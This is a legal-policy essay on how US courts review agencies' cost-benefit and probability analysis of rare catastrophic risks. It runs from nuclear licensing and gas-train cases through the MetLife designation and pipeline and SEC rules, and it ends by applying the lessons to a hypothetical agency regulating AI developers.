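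The Supreme Court reversed in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* on June 6, 1983. It held that the zero was not arbitrary in the context of the whole table, which the commission had designed as a cautious estimate. The commission had also concluded that the uncertainty about waste storage was too small to change any individual licensing decision. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* quotes the opinion's best-known line, that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency works within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

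Phillips-Robins (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that the Supreme Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. *Baltimore Gas* is an example, but there the Court found that the commission had considered and disclosed the environmental effects, and other entries in the table leaned towards caution. The case would give much less support to an agency that simply wrote down a zero.

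Two months later a federal appeals court considered a case in which an agency had calculated a probability. New York City had effectively banned trucks from carrying spent reactor fuel through its streets in 1976, so a laboratory on Long Island had to send its fuel across the Sound by barge. In 1981 the Department of Transportation issued a national rule that put large radioactive shipments on interstate highways, with bypasses around cities where available. The department said the rule would override local bans like New York's. It did not prepare an environmental impact statement because it expected no significant effect on the environment.

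The Department of Transportation relied mainly on two technical reports. According to *City of New York v. United States Department of Transportation*, the Justice Department's brief defending the rule, the reports put the chance of the worst credible accident in New York City at 0.000000003 a year, or about once in 300 million years. Even if that accident killed a million people, the expected toll would be only 0.003 deaths a year, or $39,000 a year at $13 million a life.

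The trial judge in *City of New York v. U.S. Dept. of Transp* found the department's treatment of rare, severe accidents inadequate. In 1983, Judge Newman of the Second Circuit reversed that decision and upheld the rule. He treated overall risk as the seriousness of an accident discounted by its improbability, which is its expected value. Judge Oakes dissented.

The city complained that the department had left human error and sabotage out of the probability. The Justice Department replied that the reports had examined human error and found it too unlikely to affect the result. It said that protecting shipments against sabotage was the NRC's job and that nobody could quantify the risk. This reply is only partly convincing, because a figure as low as 3 in a billion covers only the causes the analysts included. An omitted cause with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would be about 33 times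 as likely as everything they had counted. But even if it killed a million people, that would add only 0.1 expected deaths a year. The department's conclusion was wrong only if sabotage was much more likely than that.

### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

The NRC later made a similar argument about terrorism and lost. In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the commission to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the site. The commission had no estimate of the probability of an attack and said no method could produce a reliable one. It refused to study the effects in its environmental review and approved the storage facility.

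In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Thomas rejected all four of the commission's reasons. One was that an attack was too remote and speculative to consider, but the commission was conducting a "top to bottom" security review against the same threat. Since 1977 it had also required plants to prepare for hypothetical attackers of a specified number, with specified training and weapons. The commission had also not answered the group's claim that the new store would attract an attack.

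Thomas thought the commission's argument about numbers was irrelevant because the commission could study how terrorists might attack, where the store was vulnerable and how much radioactive material might escape without knowing the probability of an attack. The commission had itself recommended this approach in a 1983 draft policy for sabotage and other causes of accidents on which there was little data. It had suggested using scenarios and the judgment of qualified experts, expressed in numbers or in words.

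Phillips-Robins goes further and doubts that decision-makers can avoid probabilities at all. A person who takes the New York subway tomorrow must think the chance of an attack that day is negligible, even if they insist that nobody can put a number on it. By the same logic, the NRC made a rough judgment about terrorism when it licensed the store. Such a judgment may not be accurate, but an agency that makes one has good reason to state its assumption so that others can challenge it.

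The commission's third reason was that NEPA no longer required agencies to analyse the worst case. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality had replaced that requirement with a duty to summarize credible evidence, a rule Farber later proposed as a model. Thomas agreed about the law, but said the group had asked for the range of likely effects of an attack, not the worst case. The commission's last reason was secrecy. Thomas answered that the commission could withhold sensitive findings and still receive information from the public.

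The court sent the case back without deciding how likely an attack was or how the commission should study it. The decision also doesn't require agencies to examine every frightening possibility. In 1988 the same court had refused to make the Air Force study nuclear war before it built a communications network, because the link between the network and a war was too speculative. The Diablo Canyon group explained more directly how the project could lead to harm, and the government's own spending supported that explanation. The decision is harder to reconcile with the New York trucking case, in which the Second Circuit let an agency leave out sabotage. The best explanation is probably that the Department of Transportation could leave nuclear security to the NRC, whereas the NRC had no other agency to rely on.

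### Spent fuel and pool fires

In 2010 the NRC found that plants could safely store spent fuel for sixty years after their licences expired, instead of thirty. It also predicted that a permanent repository would be ready "when necessary". The government had recently abandoned its plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain after twenty years of work, and it had no other site in mind.

In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2012), Chief Judge Sentelle found gaps in the commission's analysis of three dangers.

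| Danger | What the commission had | What the court found missing |
|---|---|---|
| No repository is ever built | "Reasonable assurance" that one would be | The effects of leaving fuel at the plants permanently |
| Storage pools leak | Past leaks with negligible short-term effects on health | A study of leaks during the extra years |
| Fuel catches fire after losing its water | Studies that found a fire extremely unlikely | Any study of what a fire would do |

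Sentelle pointed out that the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of their location or luck. The commission also cited its inspection program, but he thought this amounted to saying that leaks would not happen because the NRC was "on duty".

The ruling on fires matters most for catastrophic risks. Sentelle wrote that an agency must generally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It may leave out the consequences only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. Probability alone is a poor guide to the expected harm.

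Sentelle rejected the challengers' argument that the commission needed a full impact statement unless the risk was remote and speculative. Once an agency has looked at both probability and consequences, it can still conclude that the expected harm is insignificant, and courts will give that conclusion considerable deference. The court vacated the commission's decision because the commission had looked at only one of the two.

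The commission then prepared a full impact statement. It analysed how leaks could start and spread, including leaks that went undetected for a long time, and treated inspections as only one of several protections. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld this more thorough study without requiring the commission to show that the danger was any smaller. It accepted that an agency can base predictions on incomplete data if the record supports its assumptions.

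### Gas trains

In 2020 a safety agency within the Department of Transportation allowed railways to carry liquefied natural gas without a permit in specially designed tank cars. The gas is methane cooled to −260°F. If it escapes, it can explode, burn at 2,426°F or spread as a freezing, flammable cloud. The rule did not limit the number of gas cars in a train or set a mandatory speed limit, and one company was considering trains of 80 cars. Environmental groups claimed that 22 cars would contain as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

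The agency had more evidence about accidents than the NRC had about terrorism. Railways had used similar cars for fifty years to carry other very cold liquids. Between 1980 and 2017 there were 14 cases of damage in transit, and in three, cargo escaped through both the inner and outer tanks. The agency called this an excellent safety record, found the probability of an accident "low", and decided that it didn't need an impact statement. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, did not find the record compelling because so few of the cars were in use.

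The board's objection is partly statistical. A short record cannot rule out a small chance of disaster, and neither can fifty safe years in an industry. That chance might be tolerable for an ordinary cargo, but not for one that could destroy a neighbourhood.

On January 17, 2025, in *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Pan of the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule. She held that calling the probability "low" was plainly not enough when the harm could be so grave. Derailments in Kansas in 2011 and Louisiana in 2014 had each broken open both tanks of a car, so a third such accident was neither remote nor speculative. Nobody died in either, but only two or three cars of ethylene or argon had derailed each time. The agency acknowledged that railways did not carry those liquids in the quantities its rule would allow for natural gas.

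Pan also noticed that the chance of a release depends on how often trains derail and how often a derailment breaks open a car, and that the agency had evidence only on the second. The rule required a thicker outer tank. In a comparison of three similar derailments, cars with tanks of that thickness had 62 to 69 percent fewer punctures, but a quarter of them still broke open. If a derailment involved ten such cars and each had an independent 25 percent chance of breaking, the chance of at least one breach would be 94 percent. An agency that allows trains of unlimited length therefore needs to estimate the risk for a whole train.

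### How remote is remote?

The cases do not settle how unlikely an accident must be before an agency can ignore its consequences. Sentelle's test in 2012 was whether the probability was effectively zero. In the gas-train case, the D.C. Circuit cited a 1975 decision of its own for the proposition that a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion is "remote". Pan's opinion gives no unit for that range, and whether a risk falls within it can depend on the unit. If each of the country's 94 operating reactors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 in 1,060 a year, or nearly 2 percent over a twenty-year licence renewal.

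A cut-off based on probability alone also ignores the size of the disaster. The table applies both ends of the court's range to two accidents, assuming that the probabilities are yearly.

| Yearly chance | Deaths in the accident | Expected deaths per year | Value at $13 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.00001 | $130 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 million | 0.01 | $130,000 |
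| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | $1.3 billion |

An agency that dismissed every risk in this range as remote would lose almost nothing in the first row and $1.3 billion a year in the last. The courts' alternative test, whether the combination of probability and harm is small enough, is much better suited to catastrophic tail risks. Phillips-Robins proposed telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. Ignoring risks for this reason is not unusual at some agencies. A cost-benefit analysis should include the calculation even when the agency expects a small result, so that readers can see whether the low probability or the limited harm explains it.

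### Deference after *Seven County*

Four months after the gas-train decision, the Supreme Court told lower courts to be more restrained in NEPA cases. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The decision limits courts to asking whether the agency addressed the project's environmental consequences and feasible alternatives, and whether it explained itself reasonably. The agency decides how broad and detailed its study should be, and courts should not "micromanage" those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness."

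The D.C. Circuit's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), decided on July 21, applied this approach to reactor accidents. The NRC had concluded that the risk from severe accidents at plants with renewed licences was small. It based this on "probability-weighted consequences", or expected harm, and supported it with an appendix of more than 100 pages. Two environmental groups argued that the commission had not properly considered ageing parts or climate change. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025) reports that Judge Millett asked at the hearing how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk rather than "the risk to come".

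The court nevertheless ruled for the commission, mainly because of the margin for error in the commission's risk estimates. In 1996 the commission had set a deliberately high estimate of accident risk and still judged it small. Its newer estimates were, on average, about 120 times lower. The commission expected some other factors to raise the risk by a factor of four or five, but even a fivefold increase would leave it 24 times below the 1996 figure. According to the section on climate change reproduced in FindLaw's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, nobody had offered any estimate, or even speculation, that worse storms could use up much of that margin.

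This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, provided the original estimate really was high. An agency doesn't have to model every influence on a risk if it can show that no plausible error would change its conclusion. But a margin of 120 protects only against errors smaller than that, and it would not be enough if the commission had overlooked a cause of accidents hundreds of times more likely than those it had modelled.

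The duty to examine consequences has survived *Seven County*. The D.C. Circuit distinguished its 2012 decision on spent fuel, rather than treating it as obsolete, because the commission had now studied future accidents and cited its safety programs only in support. But courts have less power to demand deeper analysis. In 2012 Sentelle insisted on a closer look at future leaks, and a court today would probably be slower to do so if the agency had made a reasonable attempt.

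The gas-train decision is more vulnerable. Pan applied an older test that required an agency to make a "convincing case" that an effect was insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a court's duty to accept any reasonable choice. The result might still survive, because the agency had prepared no impact statement, gave no probability and had evidence on only half of the risk. The Diablo Canyon decision is also weaker than it was. An agency could now explain that studying terrorism would add little to its decision, and a court would have to take that explanation seriously. The Council on Environmental Quality has also since withdrawn the regulations that Judge Thomas cited. But deference would not have excused the contradiction between the NRC's security program and its claim that attacks were too remote to consider.

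*Seven County* may help an agency less in a dispute over a cost-benefit analysis. The Court justified its deference by describing NEPA as a "purely procedural statute", but a law that limits when an agency may impose costs is not purely procedural. An agency defending a probability estimate could instead rely on *Baltimore Gas*, which based deference on scientific expertise. *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted* (2025), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, confirms that this deference survived the overruling of *Chevron*.

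### When the challenger says the agency did too much

In the nuclear and gas-train cases, the challengers wanted the government to take a rare disaster more seriously. A company challenging a safety rule, such as an AI developer, would argue that the agency took one too seriously. Under *State Farm*, the same standard of review applies to both challenges, so an agency that regulates is entitled to the same deference on technical questions as one that declines to. But the evidence that helped agencies in the NEPA cases could hurt them when they defend a safety rule.

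The NRC could safely exaggerate the risk of an accident because it was trying to show that the risk was small. An agency justifying a rule has to show that the risk is large enough, so exaggeration inflates the rule's benefit. Suppose the agency assumes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, and adopts a $50 million rule that would eliminate the danger. The benefit appears to be $130 million a year. If the assumption is 120 times too high, as the NRC's was on average, the true benefit is about $1.1 million. The agency should therefore report a central estimate as well as a cautious one, and show whether the rule's benefits still exceed its costs at the low end of the range.

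The company could also call the disaster remote and speculative. The NEPA cases allow an agency to leave out the consequences of such a risk, but none of them forbids an agency to consider those consequences. The agency could cite the gas-train opinion, in which Pan wrote that a person of "ordinary prudence" would take even a low risk of such an accident into account. She added in a footnote that the court had no opinion on which safety measures were worth adopting. The agency would have to defend the cost of its own measures under the statute that authorized them.

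## MetLife and financial collapse: must a regulator estimate the likelihood?

In 2015 MetLife, a large life insurer, sued a federal council that had placed it under stricter supervision. The council had acted because MetLife's collapse could damage the whole financial system, but it had not estimated how likely a collapse was. The NRC had done the reverse, and lost its 2012 case because it relied on the low probability of a fire without examining the consequences.

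### How the council reached its decision

In the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at a few large nonbank companies, such as the insurer AIG, spread through the financial system. Congress responded by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and most of its other members are financial regulators. It can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which must then limit the company's borrowing, set requirements for its capital and cash, and make it plan for its failure.

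The Act allows this if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States." It lists ten factors for the council to consider, including the company's debts, its dealings with other large firms and the regulation it already faces. It adds any other "risk-related factors" the council "deems appropriate." The Act also allows designation because of the nature or scale of a company's activities, but the council did not use that standard for MetLife.

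Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) writes in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that MetLife met with the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife on December 18, 2014.

The council assumed that MetLife was already in distress, meaning about to become insolvent or default. It then traced two ways the damage could spread. MetLife's creditors and trading partners could lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone who held similar ones. The council did not estimate how likely the distress was, or what designation would cost MetLife. The Federal Reserve had not yet written its requirements for insurers, so nobody knew exactly what they would cost.

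### The ruling

In March 2016, Collyer, a federal trial judge in Washington, ordered the council to rescind the designation. She rejected MetLife's argument that its large foreign business made it ineligible. But she found that the council had departed from its own guidance on two points without explanation, and that either departure was enough to decide the case. She also found that the council had wrongly refused to consider cost.

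One departure concerned MetLife's vulnerability to distress. The council's 2012 guidance had sorted the statutory factors into six categories. The council would use three of them (size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing a company's services) to assess how much damage the company's distress would do. It would use the other three (debt, reliance on funding that could become unavailable, and existing regulation) to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, the council used all six categories to assess the damage that MetLife's distress would do.

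An agency may change its approach if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. The council's lawyers insisted that it had not changed its approach, because it had promised to assess vulnerability, not likelihood. Collyer saw no real difference between the two, since the council itself had written that heavily indebted and lightly regulated companies were "more likely to be more vulnerable." At the hearing, the lawyers added that MetLife was asking for a "falsely precise" analysis. Collyer thought this argument came too late. The council had also originally used the argument to interpret the statute, not to justify abandoning its guidance.

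This part of the ruling is fairly narrow. Collyer held the council to an analysis it had announced, and the council remained free to announce a different one. She did not hold that the Dodd-Frank Act requires an estimate of likelihood.

The other departure concerned the size of the harm. Under the 2012 guidance, a threat to financial stability had to be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy." The council added up what others had at stake if MetLife failed, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, and wrote that the holders "could sustain losses." It never estimated how much they would lose, which institutions would then have to sell assets, or how those sales would destabilize markets.

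The council also refused to subtract $48.7 billion in collateral, the assets that creditors could take if MetLife did not pay. It reasoned that creditors who sold the collateral would push prices down, so the danger would only take another form. That may be true, but it did not quantify the danger from falling prices either. Collyer concluded that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." This is her most persuasive point, and it holds whether or not an agency has to estimate likelihood, because an agency that assumes a disaster still has to show what the disaster would do.

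On cost, the council pointed out that other provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act require a cost-benefit analysis and this one does not. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument and read "appropriate" to include cost. Because the Dodd-Frank Act refers only to appropriate "risk-related" factors, she also had to connect cost to risk. She reasoned that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken MetLife and make its distress more likely, a claim the council had never addressed. She also refused to let the council put off considering cost until the Federal Reserve wrote its requirements.

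Her reasoning on cost is the easiest to attack. In *Michigan*, EPA could regulate power plants only if it found regulation "appropriate", whereas in the Dodd-Frank Act the word describes which extra factors the council chooses to consider. Her link between cost and risk also covers only costs large enough to endanger the company. The broader presumption in *Michigan*, that an agency must pay some attention to cost unless Congress indicates otherwise, would have given her firmer support. The council could still have replied that Congress did indicate otherwise by listing ten factors about risk.

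### Waiting for a measurable probability

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the council's method. The council argued that Congress wanted it to act well before a crisis, and that nobody can predict years ahead which company will fail. On September 10, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported that its assets exceeded its debts by $28 billion. Two days later, experts from the country's biggest banks could not agree whether it was solvent, and on September 15 it declared bankruptcy. One commercial measure of the likelihood of default stayed below 5 percent for AIG until the day the Federal Reserve rescued it. Designating a company and writing requirements for it can take years, so a council that waited for signs of imminent failure would usually act too late.

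The council also had a good argument from the text of the Act, which directs it to designate companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress. It also feared that officially finding a company likely to fail would make creditors rush to withdraw their money, causing the failure. Bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential partly for this reason.

Critics answered that this method removes the main limit on the council's power. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief in the case, objected that the council had never asked how plausible MetLife's distress was. Almost any large enough company looks dangerous once an agency assumes it is collapsing, however carefully its managers run it.

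A simple calculation shows what the council's method leaves out. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would halve the yearly chance of collapse. One estimate cited to the council put AIG's compliance costs at $100 million to $150 million a year, while MetLife claimed designation would cost it billions. The table uses yearly costs of $125 million and $2 billion.

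| Yearly chance of collapse | Expected loss avoided per year | Net benefit at a cost of $125 million | Net benefit at a cost of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | +$4.9 billion | +$3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | +$375 million | −$1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | −$120 million | −$2 billion |

The council would have designated the company in all three rows, because the consequences of a collapse are the same in each. To distinguish the rows, it would have needed at least a rough idea of how likely a collapse was. An agency with a duty to weigh costs against benefits therefore has to consider likelihood, even if its statute doesn't mention it.

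The council replied that the Federal Reserve must adjust its requirements to each company's riskiness, so a safe company need not carry the same burden as a risky one. This adjustment could lower the cost in the bottom row, but it does not explain why the council should designate a safe company at all.

A cost-benefit case requires much less than a forecast of a particular failure, which the evidence about Lehman and AIG shows is hard to make. At the lower cost, designation breaks even when the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 4,000. A 1 percent chance is 40 times that, though well below the 5 percent level that the council treated as a warning. The council could have published the break-even figure and explained why MetLife's chance of collapse was probably higher. Few creditors would panic on learning that regulators put a company's yearly chance of failure above 1 in 4,000. At a cost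 of $2 billion, however, the break-even chance is 1 in 250, and the council would have needed considerably better evidence.

### The dropped appeal and the changing guidance

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, as Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. The government appealed in April 2016, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Notice of Appeal* (2016), but dropped the appeal in 2018, after Trump took office, so the appeals court never decided whether Collyer was right. In its 2023 guidance, the Financial Stability Oversight Council cited only four designations of nonbank companies, all from 2013 and 2014.

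In the 2018 settlement, the council maintained that the designation had been lawful. MetLife gave up any right to argue that the ruling on cost bound the council in later proceedings. Collyer declined to withdraw the part of her opinion that rescinded the designation, but she wrote that the opinion was "not binding on others" and had only whatever persuasive value it might carry.

The council has since changed its guidance under each new administration, much as EPA did with its mercury finding.

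| Guidance | Likelihood of distress | Cost-benefit analysis | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Required, as Collyer read it | None | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Required | Required | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | Removed | Removed | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Required | Required | "Severe damage" to the economy |

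In 2019 the council also decided to let existing regulators deal with a risk before it considered designating any company. Two former chairs of the council and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve estimated that designating a company under this guidance would take six years or more.

The council dropped these steps in November 2023. It argued, correctly, that Collyer had required an estimate of likelihood only because of the 2012 guidance. On cost, it argued that she had overlooked the word "deems", which lets the council choose the additional factors it considers. It also rejected her link between cost and risk, reasoning that even if the expense weakened a company, that company's distress would do no more damage.

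A designation under the 2023 guidance would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge over likelihood. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the statute for itself, but the words "in the event of" favour the council. The word "deems" helps the council on cost, because *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give agencies discretion through such terms. The council also cited a 2019 decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that "appropriate" does not always require an agency to consider cost. But the council would still have to trace the damage much more carefully than it did for MetLife.

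In March 2026, under Trump, the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed to restore both requirements. Its *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) would commit the council to designating a company only if the expected benefits justify the expected costs. The council would quantify the likelihood of distress where possible and otherwise rely on indicators such as market prices, accounting data and the history of similar companies. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the proposal as consistent with both the 2019 guidance and Collyer's opinion.

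The proposal partly accepts the council's earlier point that failures are unpredictable. The council would have to evaluate what could cause a company's distress as part of estimating the benefits of designation, but it would not have to find that distress is "reasonably likely". This is a sensible compromise, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify considerable expense.

The council would assess each company on the assumption that the economy was weak and the financial industry under stress, so its estimate could be mistaken for the company's average yearly chance of collapse. Suppose a company had a 20 percent chance of collapsing in such a period, which came once every 25 years, and almost no chance otherwise. Its average yearly chance would be about 0.8 percent. If the council used 20 percent as the yearly figure in its cost-benefit analysis, it would overstate the benefits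 by a factor of 25.

In *Comment to FSOC* (2026), Public Citizen joined Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club in opposing the proposal because it would make risky companies harder to designate. On July 15, the council heard a summary of the public comments and was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the council's September 29 meeting, mentions votes on a budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

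The council has concluded that the proposed guidance would not be binding. But the council could not safely ignore it, because Collyer wrote that an agency must explain a change of position even when it departs from guidance that merely interprets a statute. A later council that wanted to designate a company without estimating likelihood would have to acknowledge that it was changing its approach, as the council did in 2023.

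### Designating an AI developer

An agency with similar powers over AI could reason in the same way. It might designate a developer for strict supervision because terrorists could use the developer's model to kill a million people. If the agency assumed that the terrorists obtained the model and succeeded, the consequences would justify almost any requirement.

Collyer's objection to the council's loss estimates would apply directly. A list of a model's dangerous abilities, like a list of MetLife's exposures, does not predict any particular harm. The agency would have to explain how an attacker could use those abilities to cause mass deaths. It would also have to account for the developer's safeguards and the difficulty of carrying out an attack, as the council should have accounted for collateral.

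In other respects, the AI agency would be in a weaker position than the council. The council's statute required it to consider what would happen if a company were in distress, and an AI agency could rely on that argument only if Congress gave it similar instructions. The council also assumed a kind of event that had happened before. Large financial companies have failed, and economists have estimated the cost of the crises that followed, although their estimates differ by trillions of dollars. No AI model has caused a catastrophe on that scale, so an agency that assumed one would be assuming what its critics doubt.

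The AI agency could not rely on the fear of a run either. Telling creditors that an insurer might fail can cause it to fail, but a public warning that terrorists might misuse a model does not normally cause the misuse. The agency might need to keep some details secret from attackers, but it could still do the analysis.

It could also gather evidence by testing, which the council could not do because nobody can make an insurer collapse to see what happens. Testers can try to steal a model or break through its safeguards before the developer releases it. Their results would show how difficult some of the steps necessary for a catastrophe are, but would not give its probability.

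If the AI agency wrote its own requirements, it could estimate their cost before imposing them, whereas the council had to designate MetLife before the Federal Reserve had decided what to require. The AI agency would also have less excuse for leaving cost out. The council noted in 2023 that the White House order on cost-benefit analysis does not cover the designation of a single company, because that is not a regulation, but a binding rule for every developer above a certain size would be a regulation.

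## Pipeline and financial rules: how closely courts check the numbers

Many regulators have statutes that tell them to consider a rule's economic effects, so they cannot argue, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council could when MetLife sued, that Congress had not asked them to compare costs with benefits. In four cases between 2011 and 2024, federal appeals courts struck down all or part of a pipeline or securities rule because the economic analysis was inadequate. In two other cases, the D.C. Circuit accepted the analysis although the agency had put no dollar value on the main benefit.

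### Valves for rare ruptures

In 2010 a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, burst and exploded, starting a fire. The disaster killed eight people, injured 51 and destroyed or damaged more than 100 homes. Gas kept flowing from the pipe for 95 minutes. Congress then told the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which also wrote the gas-train rule, to require automatic or remote-controlled shut-off valves on new transmission pipelines if appropriate. Transmission pipelines carry gas and oil over long distances, but PHMSA's 2022 rule also covered some gathering pipelines, which collect gas and oil from wells. Two trade associations challenged that part of the rule.

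By statute, PHMSA may issue a standard only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits" justify its costs. Clinton's order uses nearly the same words, but companies can enforce only the statute in court. The statute also requires PHMSA to publish a risk assessment with its proposal, so that expert committees and the public can examine the costs and benefits before the standard becomes final.

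In *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2023), Judge Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit found nothing in PHMSA's proposed rule about the costs or benefits for gathering pipelines. PHMSA disclosed only in the final rule that it had applied its transmission pipeline data to them. It estimated that the equipment costs twice as much where an operator has only a manual valve, and it conceded that gathering operators might have fewer modern valves. PHMSA replied that the rule covered so few gathering pipelines that the total cost would rise very little. Ginsburg pointed out that this compared the cost for gathering pipelines with the rule's total cost, when the question was whether the benefits for those pipelines justified the cost.

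PHMSA gave no figure for the benefits because it had no detailed projection of the accidents the valves would prevent. Ginsburg rejected this excuse because estimating benefits always requires projections. PHMSA had also admitted that it might be able to estimate the benefits for hazardous liquid pipelines. It relied instead on a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which assumed a worst-case rupture had occurred and calculated how much damage the valves would avoid. Ginsburg wrote that a rational analysis must also consider the probability of a rupture. PHMSA could have estimated that probability from its detailed records of pipeline accidents.

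Suppose a valve would save $20 million in the worst kind of rupture, and such a rupture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Over 40 years, the valve's expected benefit is about $80,000 before discounting. An analysis that assumes the rupture will happen puts the benefit at $20 million, or 250 times as much.

The Oak Ridge researchers had also found that valves on gas pipelines produced no net safety benefit unless they closed within 10 minutes of the rupture, because most of the severe damage happens early. PHMSA gave operators 30 minutes after identifying the rupture to close them. It expected operators to act faster than the rule required but did not explain why. Even an accurate probability would not have justified the rule for gas pipelines, because PHMSA also had to show that the valves would reduce the harm. The court vacated the rule only for gathering pipelines, the remedy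 both sides wanted if PHMSA lost.

### Safety margins without a price

PHMSA lost again the following year, this time over costs. In *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA* (2024), Judge Pan reviewed five standards for inspecting and repairing gas pipelines under the same statute and vacated all or part of four.

One change concerned cracks. Operators already had to repair a flaw immediately if they expected the pipe to fail at or below 110 percent of its maximum operating pressure. PHMSA raised this threshold to 125 percent for cracks. It said the old margin was inadequate but did not estimate what the extra repairs would cost.

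PHMSA also set a deadline for re-examining dents that operators left unrepaired. An operator had to estimate how long the pipe would last and divide by five, so a pipe with ten years left had to be re-examined within two years. The industry had proposed dividing by two, which would have allowed five years. PHMSA cited an industry publication that recommended a factor between two and five, but again gave no costs. The deadline was part of an exemption from the normal repair requirements, and the court vacated both the deadline and the exemption's procedures. PHMSA had asked the court to vacate the procedures too if it lost, and the industry group had opposed that request.

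In the other two cases, PHMSA's description of the costs was wrong or contradictory. It claimed that one repair standard would cost nothing because an industry standard already required the repairs, but the industry standard covered only pipes with an older type of weld. It also wrote that new corrosion monitoring would add no costs, but said two pages later that the costs were hard to determine.

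Engineers routinely add safety margins against rare failures. A larger margin nearly always makes a pipe safer, so an agency that considers only safety has no reason to stop at any particular number. Pan did not say that PHMSA's margins were too large. When PHMSA's lawyers argued that the newer welds had a high risk of failure, Pan answered that this argument concerned benefits and could not replace an estimate of costs.

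The court upheld the fifth standard, although PHMSA expected no measurable benefit from it. This is a weak precedent for other agencies, because PHMSA also expected negligible costs, and the industry group had preserved only an objection to a wording change. Pan left open how far an agency may combine the costs and benefits of related provisions instead of analysing each one.

### The rule's own effect

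To show the benefits of corrosion monitoring, PHMSA cited nearly 150 incidents that had caused $200 million in damage over 12 years, or about $17 million a year. The rule's benefit is only the share of that damage that monitoring would prevent. If it prevented a tenth, the benefit would be $1.7 million a year.

An agency also has to account for existing safeguards. Suppose accidents would cause an expected loss of $130 million a year without any precautions. Existing rules prevent 80 percent of that, leaving $26 million, and a new rule would halve the remainder. The new rule is worth $13 million a year, so an agency that counted the full $130 million as the rule's benefit would overstate it tenfold.

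The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced this problem with a 2010 rule that required companies to include shareholders' own board candidates in the voting materials they send out. Shareholders could use the rule if they had held at least 3 percent of the voting power for three years. The SEC's statutes require it to consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". The D.C. Circuit interprets this as a duty to determine the rule's economic implications as best the SEC can.

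In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Ginsburg held that the SEC had failed to do this, and the court vacated the rule. The SEC had described costs and benefits inconsistently, had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it could not, and had not answered substantial objections. According to LexPlug's *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the unquantified costs included what companies would spend opposing shareholders' candidates, and the SEC had relied on two weak studies over others that contradicted them. The court also found that the SEC had not adequately considered whether mutual fund investors' existing protections under another statute reduced the need for the rule.

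Scholars disagree about how far the court should have gone. Guynn (2013) writes that an agency could previously rely on whichever reports it found most convincing, as long as it considered the alternatives, and that *Business Roundtable* appears to make courts police the quality of the analysis. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think the court was right because the agency's analysis was seriously defective, and they say the same of *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the asbestos case. Contradictions and unanswered objections in an agency's analysis would be errors under any reading of *State Farm*, but it is harder to reconcile a court deciding which studies are persuasive with the deference courts owe agencies on questions of fact.

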